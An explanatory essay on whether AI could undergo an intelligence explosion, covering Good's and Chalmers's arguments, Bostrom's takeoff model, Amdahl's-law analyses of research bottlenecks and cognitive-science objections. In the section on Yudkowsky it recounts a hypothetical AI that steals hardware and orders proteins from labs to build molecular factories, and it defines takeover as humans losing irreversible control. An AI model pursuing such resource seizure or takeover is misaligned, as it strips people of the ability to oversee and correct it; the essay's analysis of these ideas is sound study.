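# Powerful AI without an intelligence explosion: how to assess the sceptics' bottlenecks

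## The dispute and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, until machines far surpass human ability. The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). For decades the subject belonged mainly to philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers. It became a practical one when AI systems began to do part of AI research, and economists now try to calculate how strong the effect is.

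Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, sort people in the dispute into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They trace the dispute less to technology than to philosophical disagreements about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and what path technology follows over the long run. That diagnosis suits a time when there was little to measure, but it fits the present dispute less well, because many sceptics now accept that AI may become very powerful and reject only the prediction of a sudden runaway. They argue that computing power, data, laboratory experiments, human trust and institutions are all in limited supply, and that any of them can be a bottleneck, meaning an input or step that limits the speed of a whole process however much the other inputs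 improve.

Three technical terms come up often. Training is the stage at which a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside an AI model until the model does well on examples or practice tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model; companies get it by buying specialised chips and the electricity to power them. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results before deciding what to do next. When people say that AI does AI research, they mostly mean that agents write code and run experiments for the next model.

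### Good's argument and its missing premise

The reasoning behind the explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. The version that later writers quote is in Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay they usually date to 1965. It has four steps:

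1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that such a machine is the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this condition.

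Steps 1 to 3 yield one better machine. An unending series of better machines also requires each improvement to make the next at least as easy, a premise Good left unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied it in *The Singularity* (2010), where he rebuilt the argument as a formal proof. The proof rests on what he called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He described this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack it.

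When AI systems design their own successors, the outcome depends on how the gain changes from one generation to the next. If each system designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the latest system after 25 generations is about eleven times as capable as the first, and capability keeps growing without limit. Chalmers describes a possible failure of the thesis in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However long that series runs, the total gain never passes about 21 per cent. Chalmers adds that the thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

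Whether there is an explosion also depends on how long each generation takes to build. A steady gain of 10 per cent per generation is not an explosion if each generation takes twice as long to build as the one before. Chalmers gets from "eventually" to "soon" by adding that machines beyond the human level would run on hardware much faster than brains. That is reasonable for the time research spends on thinking, but it doesn't address the time spent waiting.

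### From self-improvement to control of the world

Good wrote about machines that design machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to popularise the phrase "recursive self-improvement", described a faster process involving a single AI. He coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. In the default scenario of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), one seed AI becomes superintelligent and masters nanotechnology as fast as is physically possible, potentially giving it nearly absolute physical power. Yudkowsky told designers to plan for a takeoff lasting "weeks or hours". He thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome as well as the safest one to prepare for.

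Yudkowsky's later treatment is more useful for judging the dispute, because it compares the runaway with its alternatives. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. If improvements to an AI yield too little further improvement (*k* below one), the result is a "fizzle". If they yield slightly more than went into them, the result is a "combustion", in which the whole economy speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky loosely credits that view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has modelled economies that double in size within months without any machine being smarter than a person. If *k* is well above one, the result is an "explosion". In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI rewrites its software, buys or steals more hardware, works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences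 to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses those proteins to build molecular factories.

Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence, but its timing bears on the sceptics' arguments. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at *k* = 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes, because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a self-feeding process depends on its slowest necessary step as well as on how much each cycle adds. In the protein story, the steps that would normally be slow (the laboratory's turnaround and the failed first attempts) take almost no time.

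Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought these ideas to a wide readership, and Fisher and Severini credit his book with a huge influence on elite opinion about AI risk. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked how people might make an intelligence explosion survivable, and whether the leading project could gain a lead large enough to dominate the world. His model of the takeoff, as the chapter summary *Superintelligence 6* gives it, is a fraction:

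rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of work that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that work. The higher it is, the less intelligence each unit of work adds. Once the AI does most of the work, optimisation power grows with the AI's own intelligence. Good's argument is missing a premise about whether recalcitrance grows faster.

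### Four claims that people run together

In the rapid-takeover story a single event does everything. Pulled apart, it contains four claims:

- AI will speed up AI research.
- The speed-up will sustain itself, without further growth in people, chips or data.
- The resulting systems will quickly master science and learn to steer people.
- Such systems could take control.

A person can accept one of these and reject the next. Research can go faster for a while and then slow down as the easy discoveries run out. A self-sustaining speed-up can also stay limited to some abilities. Chalmers points out that people care about an explosion because of particular abilities, such as doing science or making weapons, and that these will explode only to the extent that they rise with the ability that drives its own improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,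 2026) models the same possibility, in which AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag. Losing control does not logically require an explosion, since people could hand decisions to steadily improving systems until they could no longer take them back.

Hardly anyone in the debate still denies that AI speeds up AI research. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, who wrote one of the fullest sceptical cases in September 2026, grants this at the start. Economists mostly question whether the speed-up can sustain itself. According to Noah Smith's newsletter *Noahpinion*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that every unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, think the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself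 but is getting stronger. Some AI researchers are sceptical for other reasons. François Chollet, who devised the ARC reasoning tests, argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings and cannot grow without limit inside one machine.

Cognitive scientists who join the sceptics tend to object to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that intelligence is a single thing a machine could have more of. Chalmers responds by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He says it needs only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others that matter. This narrows the objection to a doubt about the link. Many of the same critics also doubt that raw intelligence would give a machine command over people, who can distrust it, ignore it or consult someone else.

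Laboratory scientists mainly doubt that AI could master science quickly. Cells divide and patients recover at their own pace, and reasoning cannot replace an experiment when existing theory does not settle the answer. Doubts that AI could outpace laboratories or sway people often underlie scepticism about it taking control, because without those abilities it would have fewer ways to do so. People could still willingly delegate control to it.

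On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes at length, thinks AI research resembles mathematics in that a machine can check the results, so AI can practise until it passes the best humans. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about fifty times as much each week. Smith reduces the disagreement to whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find.

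### Superhuman without a runaway

Naam defends a position between a slowdown and an explosion. He divides self-improvement into five types. In the mildest, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the next three, it works with growing autonomy but still meets diminishing returns. In the last, returns accelerate and lead to runaway superintelligence. He sees real progress on the first two types and expects autonomous self-improvement at some point, but doubts that it will lead to the runaway type without a major conceptual breakthrough. He still expects progress to be very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, with superhuman results wherever a machine can generate unlimited practice material and check its own answers in software. This happened long ago in chess and Go and is now happening in formal mathematics, where Naam's example is the AI-generated proof that resolved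 the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Smith is agnostic about whether there will be an intelligence explosion, but he thinks that at the current rate of progress AI will become superhuman in *most* domains within a fairly small number of years, probably including robotics. Naam's forecast sounds similar, but he supports it with an explanation that AI advances quickly in fields where answers can be checked easily and reliably. Smith extends the trend into fields where checking is harder or less reliable, so he needs another reason to think it will continue there. He also observes, awkwardly for both camps, that AI went in about three years from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion.

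### Measuring capability

Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on how it is measured. Chalmers pointed out that if Good's argument succeeds on any given measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Two measures dominate the current debate, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that both have flaws.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, into one number for its general capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

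The other measure is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had an 80 per cent horizon of about three hours on coding tasks. The figure holds only for the kind of task METR tested. Naam observes that on OpenAI's own research tasks in July 2026, the 80 per cent horizon was about 15 minutes.

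Epoch's rule of thumb, as Naam reports it, is that a gain of five ECI points goes with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would then mean a horizon about nine times as long. A straight line on the ECI is thus an exponential curve in hours, so the same year of progress can look much more dramatic on a chart of time horizons than on a chart of ECI scores. Using past progress as the unit avoids this problem. If a model gains in one year what had previously taken three, progress has sped up, whichever measure shows it.

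### Loose and strict meanings

Writers use "intelligence explosion" in at least two senses. In the loose sense, it means any rapid rise to superintelligence through machines that create better machines, which is how Chalmers defines it in his reply to commentators on *The Singularity*. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for a much stronger claim, that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ordinary exponential growth never does this, since a quantity that doubles every month is still finite after a thousand years. To reach infinity, each doubling must take less time than the last. Chalmers quotes an early scenario of Yudkowsky's in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, then after three months. If the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out as a literal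 prediction, so an argument against the strict version refutes very little.

"Recursive self-improvement" is looser still. Cunningham and colleagues note that some definitions would cover almost any technology that ever helped to improve itself, while others demand full automation. "Fast takeoff" varies too; in Bostrom's scheme it takes minutes to days, and a rise over months or years is only "moderate". From here on, the terms have these meanings:

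| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, with or without human help |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up even with no more people, chips or data from outside |
| Intelligence explosion | A self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to pack several years of AI progress into one year or less |
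| Fast takeoff | AI passes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within about a year, whatever the cause |
| Takeover | AI systems gain control over decisions or resources that humans can no longer take back |

On these definitions, recursive self-improvement is already under way. A self-sustaining acceleration could still fall short of an explosion if progress sped up by only a few per cent a year. A fast takeoff could happen without a self-sustaining loop, for instance if companies added enough new chips or human researchers found a much better method.

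## Turning a claimed bottleneck into a testable prediction

Most of the bottlenecks that sceptics name are real. Whether they would prevent an intelligence explosion or only slow it a little depends on details that a bare claim leaves out. Four questions bring out those details, and they apply equally to a claim that nothing stands in the way:

1. What kind of limit is it?
2. How much would it slow the process as a whole?
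3. What result would count against the claim, and by what date?
4. Does the expert's knowledge bear on this particular claim?

### The kind of limit

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has worked in biology, believes in fast progress, but his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives a useful list of limits: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, the inherent complexity of some systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. He sorts these limits by where they come from. For a test, it helps more to sort them by what could remove them, because that determines which evidence to look for.

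| Kind of limit | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on what is possible | Predicting a chaotic system far ahead | A proof or physical law, or scores that stop rising however much skill and effort go in |
| A slow step | Waiting for cells to grow | Timed records of the step, and any cases where someone shortened or avoided it |
| A missing complementary input | Physicists with many theories and too little accelerator data | What happened when one input grew and the other did not |
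| An ability AI lacks today | Choosing which experiment to run | Test results over several years |
| A rule people impose | Ethics approval | How long approval takes, who can change the rule, and how often they have |

It is easy to put a limit in the wrong row. In peer review, for example, nearly all of the delay is waiting. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that review takes about 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Journals could cut the delay by changing their procedures, whereas faster reading by reviewers would hardly affect it.

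Complementary inputs are harder to spot, since a shortage of one shows only when another becomes plentiful. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring pilots. Cunningham and colleagues note that the harm from a shortage depends on how complementary the inputs are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how complementary research labour and computing power are.

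In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that AI already does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. He thinks four things would stay scarce: good choices of question, access to the physical world, validation of results, and institutions that can take responsibility. He raises a serious objection himself, which is that choosing questions and validating results both involve reasoning, so AI should make them less scarce too. He answers that a limit remains where a task needs something reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made. That narrows his list, because choosing good questions is largely an ability that AI lacks today and a better model could have.

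Amodei expects some limits that are rigid in the short run to loosen later, for instance if AI helps develop cell-based tests for questions that now require live animals. So anyone who claims a bottleneck should say how long they expect it to last.

### Amdahl's law

The standard way to quantify a bottleneck dates from 1967, when computer designers disagreed about whether to build machines from many processors working in parallel. Gene Amdahl of IBM objected in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary production runs were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Even if a special-purpose design halved that share, the remaining 20 per cent would limit the speedup to a factor of five, however many processors shared the rest.

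The general formula takes three lines to derive. Let a job last one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time spent on work that AI can speed up. If AI does this work s times faster, it now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster. The job then takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it runs about 9 times faster. If the same speed-up applies to only half of the work, the job takes 0.505 of the original time and runs about 2 times faster.

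| Share of work that AI speeds up (p) | Overall speed-up if s = 10 | Overall speed-up if s = 100 | Limit as s grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

It is hard to estimate p, the share of the work that AI can speed up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, works through a case where AI makes 20 per cent of the job 20 times faster and the whole job only 1.235 times faster, but the 20 per cent is illustrative rather than measured. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that AI could address 30 per cent of what holds up commercial aviation. Even perfect AI would then bring a speed-up of only about 1.4 times, and he rules out a tenfold one. He admits that the analysis is simplistic, but it is specific enough to dispute. A critic who expects a tenfold speed-up would have to show that AI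 could address at least 90 per cent.

The same calculation shows how much of the work AI must speed up for an optimistic forecast to hold. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* examines *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from April 2025 in which AI multiplies the pace of AI research by 5, then 25, then 250 and finally 2,000. Under Amdahl's assumptions, AI would have to speed up at least 80, 96, 99.6 and 99.95 per cent of the work, respectively. At 99.95 per cent, the tasks AI cannot speed up could fill no more than about one hour of a researcher's original working year.

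When AI speeds up different steps by different amounts, the project's new length is the sum of each step's original time divided by its own speed-up. Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate this for a hypothetical three-year biomedical project with 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of laboratory work and three months of biological waiting. If AI doubles the speed of everything except the waiting, which they think current systems can do, the project takes 19.5 months. If a far more advanced AI does the cognitive work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. Waiting then fills five-sixths of the time, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed three months. The speed-up would be less than sixfold with six months of waiting and six of laboratory work, and about 21-fold with one month of waiting and eleven of laboratory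 work.

A large speed-up does not guarantee quick results. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but each test took just as long. With slow tests, as in a laboratory, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.9 times faster than an ordinary one. But even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time with slow tests, compared with 9.4 with the quick tests typical of software. Luuk built the fixed test time into the model, so the simulation is not evidence that real tests cannot be shortened. It does show why a forecast should state how long the work will still take as well as the speed-up.

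### Running steps in parallel, skipping them or replacing them

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job whose steps happen in sequence and whose slow steps can't be avoided. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the limit on the overall speedup can change.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three programs, each 0.4 to 0.8 per cent serial, that a team at Sandia National Laboratories ran on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the team reported 1,016 to 1,021. They had enlarged the problems to suit the machine, and the serial part had not grown with them. They therefore did far more work in a given time, which is different from finishing the original work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this distinction to AI-assisted work, where extra agents can complete more routine tasks but do not shorten a novel task that depends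 on one person's thinking.

Laboratories can also run slow steps in parallel. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at once and completed 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the estimated manual rate. Experiments can't run in parallel when one needs the result of another. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds the same problem in AI research, where some computations must wait for earlier ones and a million AI researchers help only if they avoid repeating each other's work (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). Trammell treats this limit as dependent on present tools, so faster chips and better ways to coordinate agents would raise it.

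Needing fewer steps can speed up research as much as doing each step faster. *AI 2027* describes an AI that runs experiments no faster than people do but chooses them much better. If experiments take half of researchers' time, then by Amdahl's law, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace of research. But if each experiment becomes three times as informative, researchers need only a third as many, and the limit rises to sixfold. The post criticising the forecast replies that AI research includes many different activities, that good choices will not compensate for all of them, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

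The discussion under that post made the disagreement more precise. Its author supposed that AI could not help with 10 of 200 research activities, and that those 10 made up 1 per cent of the work, so progress could speed up at most 100 times. A commenter replied that the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" can, by definition, do the whole job of the best human researcher, and faster, so no such activities would remain. The author conceded that the objection had rested largely on a misreading of the milestones. That left two questions on which people can gather evidence: how soon such a system could exist and, more important in the commenter's view, whether its experiments would run short of computing power.

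Simulation sometimes replaces a physical step, though DeBardeleben points out that researchers need real measurements to know where they can trust it. Nobody can list such replacements in advance. Amdahl admitted that engineers had cleared one obstacle after another, even though it was hard to foresee how at the time.

### What would count against the claim, and by when

A good test distinguishes the two sides' predictions before the outcome is obvious. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* proposes tracking how many AI research tasks get faster, and by how much. If AI at least modestly speeds up a steadily wider range of tasks, the bottleneck objection is failing. If only the same few tasks get faster, and people have to supervise as much as before, the forecast was too optimistic. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a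 small language model more efficiently, to see at what size extra agents stop helping. Repeating the experiment with better coordination software would show how fast that limit rises.

Vague wording can make even a dated prediction hard to test. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* forecasters and two prominent critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It predicts that in early 2029 AI will probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". In October 2026, as DeBardeleben recounts, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced after being given about 4,000 open problems. The statement does not make clear whether such work would count. If mathematics is a science and solving a problem that someone else posed is independent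 discovery, the prediction failed more than two years early. If the phrase refers to laboratory science, or to AI choosing its own questions, the prediction is still open.

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view, that AI will change society gradually as earlier general-purpose technologies did, has a clearer failure condition. They accept that it will have failed if, within a decade, someone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. That test is fair, but its deadline is distant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add two nearer tests, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions specify a task and a comparison group, but neither has a date.

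A prediction can be tied to a milestone instead of a date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. Their estimate rose to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Anyone who accepts that forecast should raise their own estimate of such rapid progress if AI reaches that milestone.

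### Matching the expert to the claim

Many claims about bottlenecks combine what an expert knows from experience with a forecast about AI, and the two are easier to assess separately. A chemist who says that a synthesis takes three weeks has probably done it, but has no special knowledge of how fast AI research will go or whether some future system will find a route that avoids the synthesis.

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge the study's most extreme speed-ups against projects they had led. Seven thought the 25-fold figure for carrying out experiments was too high. One explained that their project had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another that they had to wait three months to see the effect of an intervention. Seven also rejected the 100-fold figure for generating hypotheses, but their experience of that task shows how hard it is for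 people, which is weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do.

An expert's own field can even provide evidence against their conclusion. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an online essay by someone with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues mainly from limits on chips, algorithms and training data. When a reader asked what neuroscience had to add, the author replied that the brain runs on about 12 watts, so there must be huge efficiency gains still to find.

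Amodei has relevant experience in biology, but he also runs a company that sells AI, so his argument is easier to trust where other people can check it. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make biology's major discoveries at least ten times faster, partly because the same few people often make several of them and partly because many could have been made earlier. For example, scientists had known of CRISPR, a component of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Biologists and historians of science can judge how much of that delay came from a missing idea and how much from missing tools.

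### Common errors

Sceptics often name a bottleneck without estimating how much it would slow progress. In *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, Dasey lists unwritten knowledge, slow validation, unpredictable systems and cautious institutions, while granting that mathematics and computer science may speed up dramatically anyway. These obstacles are real, but the list is compatible with science running anywhere from 50 per cent to 50 times faster.

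Another mistake is to assume that a slowdown means progress will stop. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* starts from the sound premise that no exponential growth lasts for ever and concludes that AI will probably level off near the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. The premise fits equally well with the view of one commenter, who expected growth to level off far above the human level. Disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 led some people to a similar conclusion and brought Narayanan and Kapoor's essay more readers. The two objected that one product release is poor evidence about the whole trajectory. They also said they had predicted that AI would affect society slowly, not that its capabilities would stop improving.

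People who expect an intelligence explosion more often extend an exponential trend without asking whether its inputs can keep growing. Trammell criticises standard growth models for assuming that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. He gives the example that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

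The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a leading test of AI research skills leaves out real difficulties, such as ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether an improvement worked. Until these difficulties are measured, it is better to calculate with a range of values than to assume that AI cannot cope with them, as a sceptic may, or to ignore them, as an enthusiast may. For example, if AI does its share of the work 100 times faster and that share could be anything from 50 to 99 per cent, the overall speed-up is between about 2 and 50 times, and the most useful thing to measure next is the share.

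## Testing arguments from the nature of intelligence

Slow experiments and scarce chips limit what an intelligent machine can achieve, but many cognitive scientists have a more basic doubt about whether a machine can simply keep becoming "more intelligent". Contributors to a June 2026 issue of *Current Directions in Psychological Science* on psychology and AI largely reject the picture of AI as a rival that will outperform people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?* Four arguments support this kind of doubt: minds depend on their surroundings, intelligence is not one quantity, every mind has limited resources, and some learning problems are too hard for any computer.

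### Bodies, cultures and situations

Chollet made the first argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he helped to found. Chollet holds that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. He argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might survive only a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild cannot learn language later. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt does little for a factory's output. As evidence, he observes that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances.

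He also appeals to mathematics. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and Chollet concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule is:

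probability of heads next = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about 67 per cent. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing, but with real coins its estimates approach the coin's actual bias. A person is more general still. Someone who sees heads-tails-tails repeat many times can predict the next flip almost with certainty, while Laplace's rule only converges on a one-third chance of heads. Generality comes in degrees, and the theorem puts no useful limit on how general a machine could become. This doesn't show that machines will become more general quickly.

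On bodies and culture, Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but he objects to inferring that it needs enough to slow everything down. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started without any human games and surpassed the whole human tradition of Go after three days of playing against itself. Go is a favourable case for him, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and practice takes only computing time. Nobody has such a simulator for a living cell or a parliament. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can do without culture where it can practise this easily, but it doesn't show how many subjects are like that.

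The point about IQ is weaker. Yudkowsky notes that human brains are all much alike, and nobody has one 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster. Such a narrow range can't show what a far bigger difference would do, just as the achievements of the smartest chimpanzee couldn't have shown that humans would never walk on the Moon. But the Moon example also supports Chollet's argument, because humans got there with knowledge accumulated over many generations, which a clever person raised in the jungle would lack.

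One measurable part of the disagreement is how much human thinking limits the speed of AI research. Chollet asserts that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers run at the same speed as before, and guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold. By Amdahl's law, if the mix of experiments stayed the same, a 50-fold speedup would mean that thinking now takes up about 98 per cent of research time, whereas Chollet's assertion implies a share close to zero. Records of how long AI projects spend on thinking and on waiting for computers would show which view is closer to the truth.

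The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues develop the cultural side of the argument by describing large AI models as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries, which gives people access to what others have worked out. On their view, it is a mistake to ask whether such a model is cleverer than a person, just as it would be to ask that of a library. That description suited early chatbots better than it suits systems that prove new theorems. It still partly applies to knowledge of the physical world, where a person or a machine has to make observations to learn something new. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist, also argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that intelligence involves far more than language, and cites young children as part of the evidence. But he objects to relying on language alone, and expects language combined with other models of thought to achieve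 a great deal.

### One quantity or many

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. He observes that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Kelly infers that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that every mind gives up some abilities to gain others. He expects AI to bring many new kinds of mind, none of them better than people at everything.

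Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, make a related criticism of the AI industry, whose creed they sum up as "Scale is all you need". Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, quotes them in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* and adds that the industry assumes intelligence is all you need. Like Naam, he expects AI to do best where feedback is quick and clear. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

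Kelly is probably right that no single scale can rank all minds, but Chalmers's restatement of Good's argument shows that a forecast of rapid progress doesn't need one. Any job draws on a limited set of abilities, and a machine that beats people at all of them will beat people at the job, even if it is worse at other things. Where one model has to trade one ability against another, a company can combine several specialised models, and Kelly expects such combinations to exceed people in many respects. His argument does apply to averages such as the ECI, which could rise while an ability that research depends on, such as choosing good questions, barely improved.

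An uneven profile may not last, however. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys work on Chollet's tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do whatever a person can. Language models at the time scored above 90 per cent in many categories of a broad knowledge test but below 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. The survey treats this as proof that knowledge and reasoning are unrelated challenges. In November the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Even distinct abilities can rise together if the same methods and money improve both.

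### Minds with limited resources

"Resource-rational" theories of the mind start from the fact that thinking takes time and effort. A real agent doesn't have unlimited time to work out the best possible action, so it has to choose how long to think and by what method, which researchers call meta-reasoning. It should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the extra time and effort. Suppose another minute of thought would raise the chance of a right answer from 80 to 85 per cent, and a right answer is worth £10. The extra minute is then worth 50 pence, so anyone whose time is worth more than 50 pence a minute should stop. By this standard many human short cuts are sensible, and an agent with cheaper computation should think for longer.

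In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. People learn from few examples because they live for less than a million hours. They split problems into subgoals because each has only one brain, and they teach and write because they cannot copy one brain's contents into another. The limit on computation affects how people solve a Rubik's cube, for example. A computer can use a huge table of stored solutions to solve any cube in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest people need about 50 moves, but their method fits into a short booklet.

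Machines and people face different bounds on their resources, so Griffiths's analysis doesn't support the argument that bounded resources rule out an intelligence explosion.

| Human limit | How machines escape it | Where a limit remains |
|---|---|---|
| Time to gather experience | Developers can supply many lifetimes of data | Fields with little data, such as cosmology; learning a new user's habits |
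| One brain of fixed capacity | Developers can add chips | Every extra calculation costs money and energy |
| No direct copying between brains | Developers can copy what one system learned into another | Work with people, who still need explanations |

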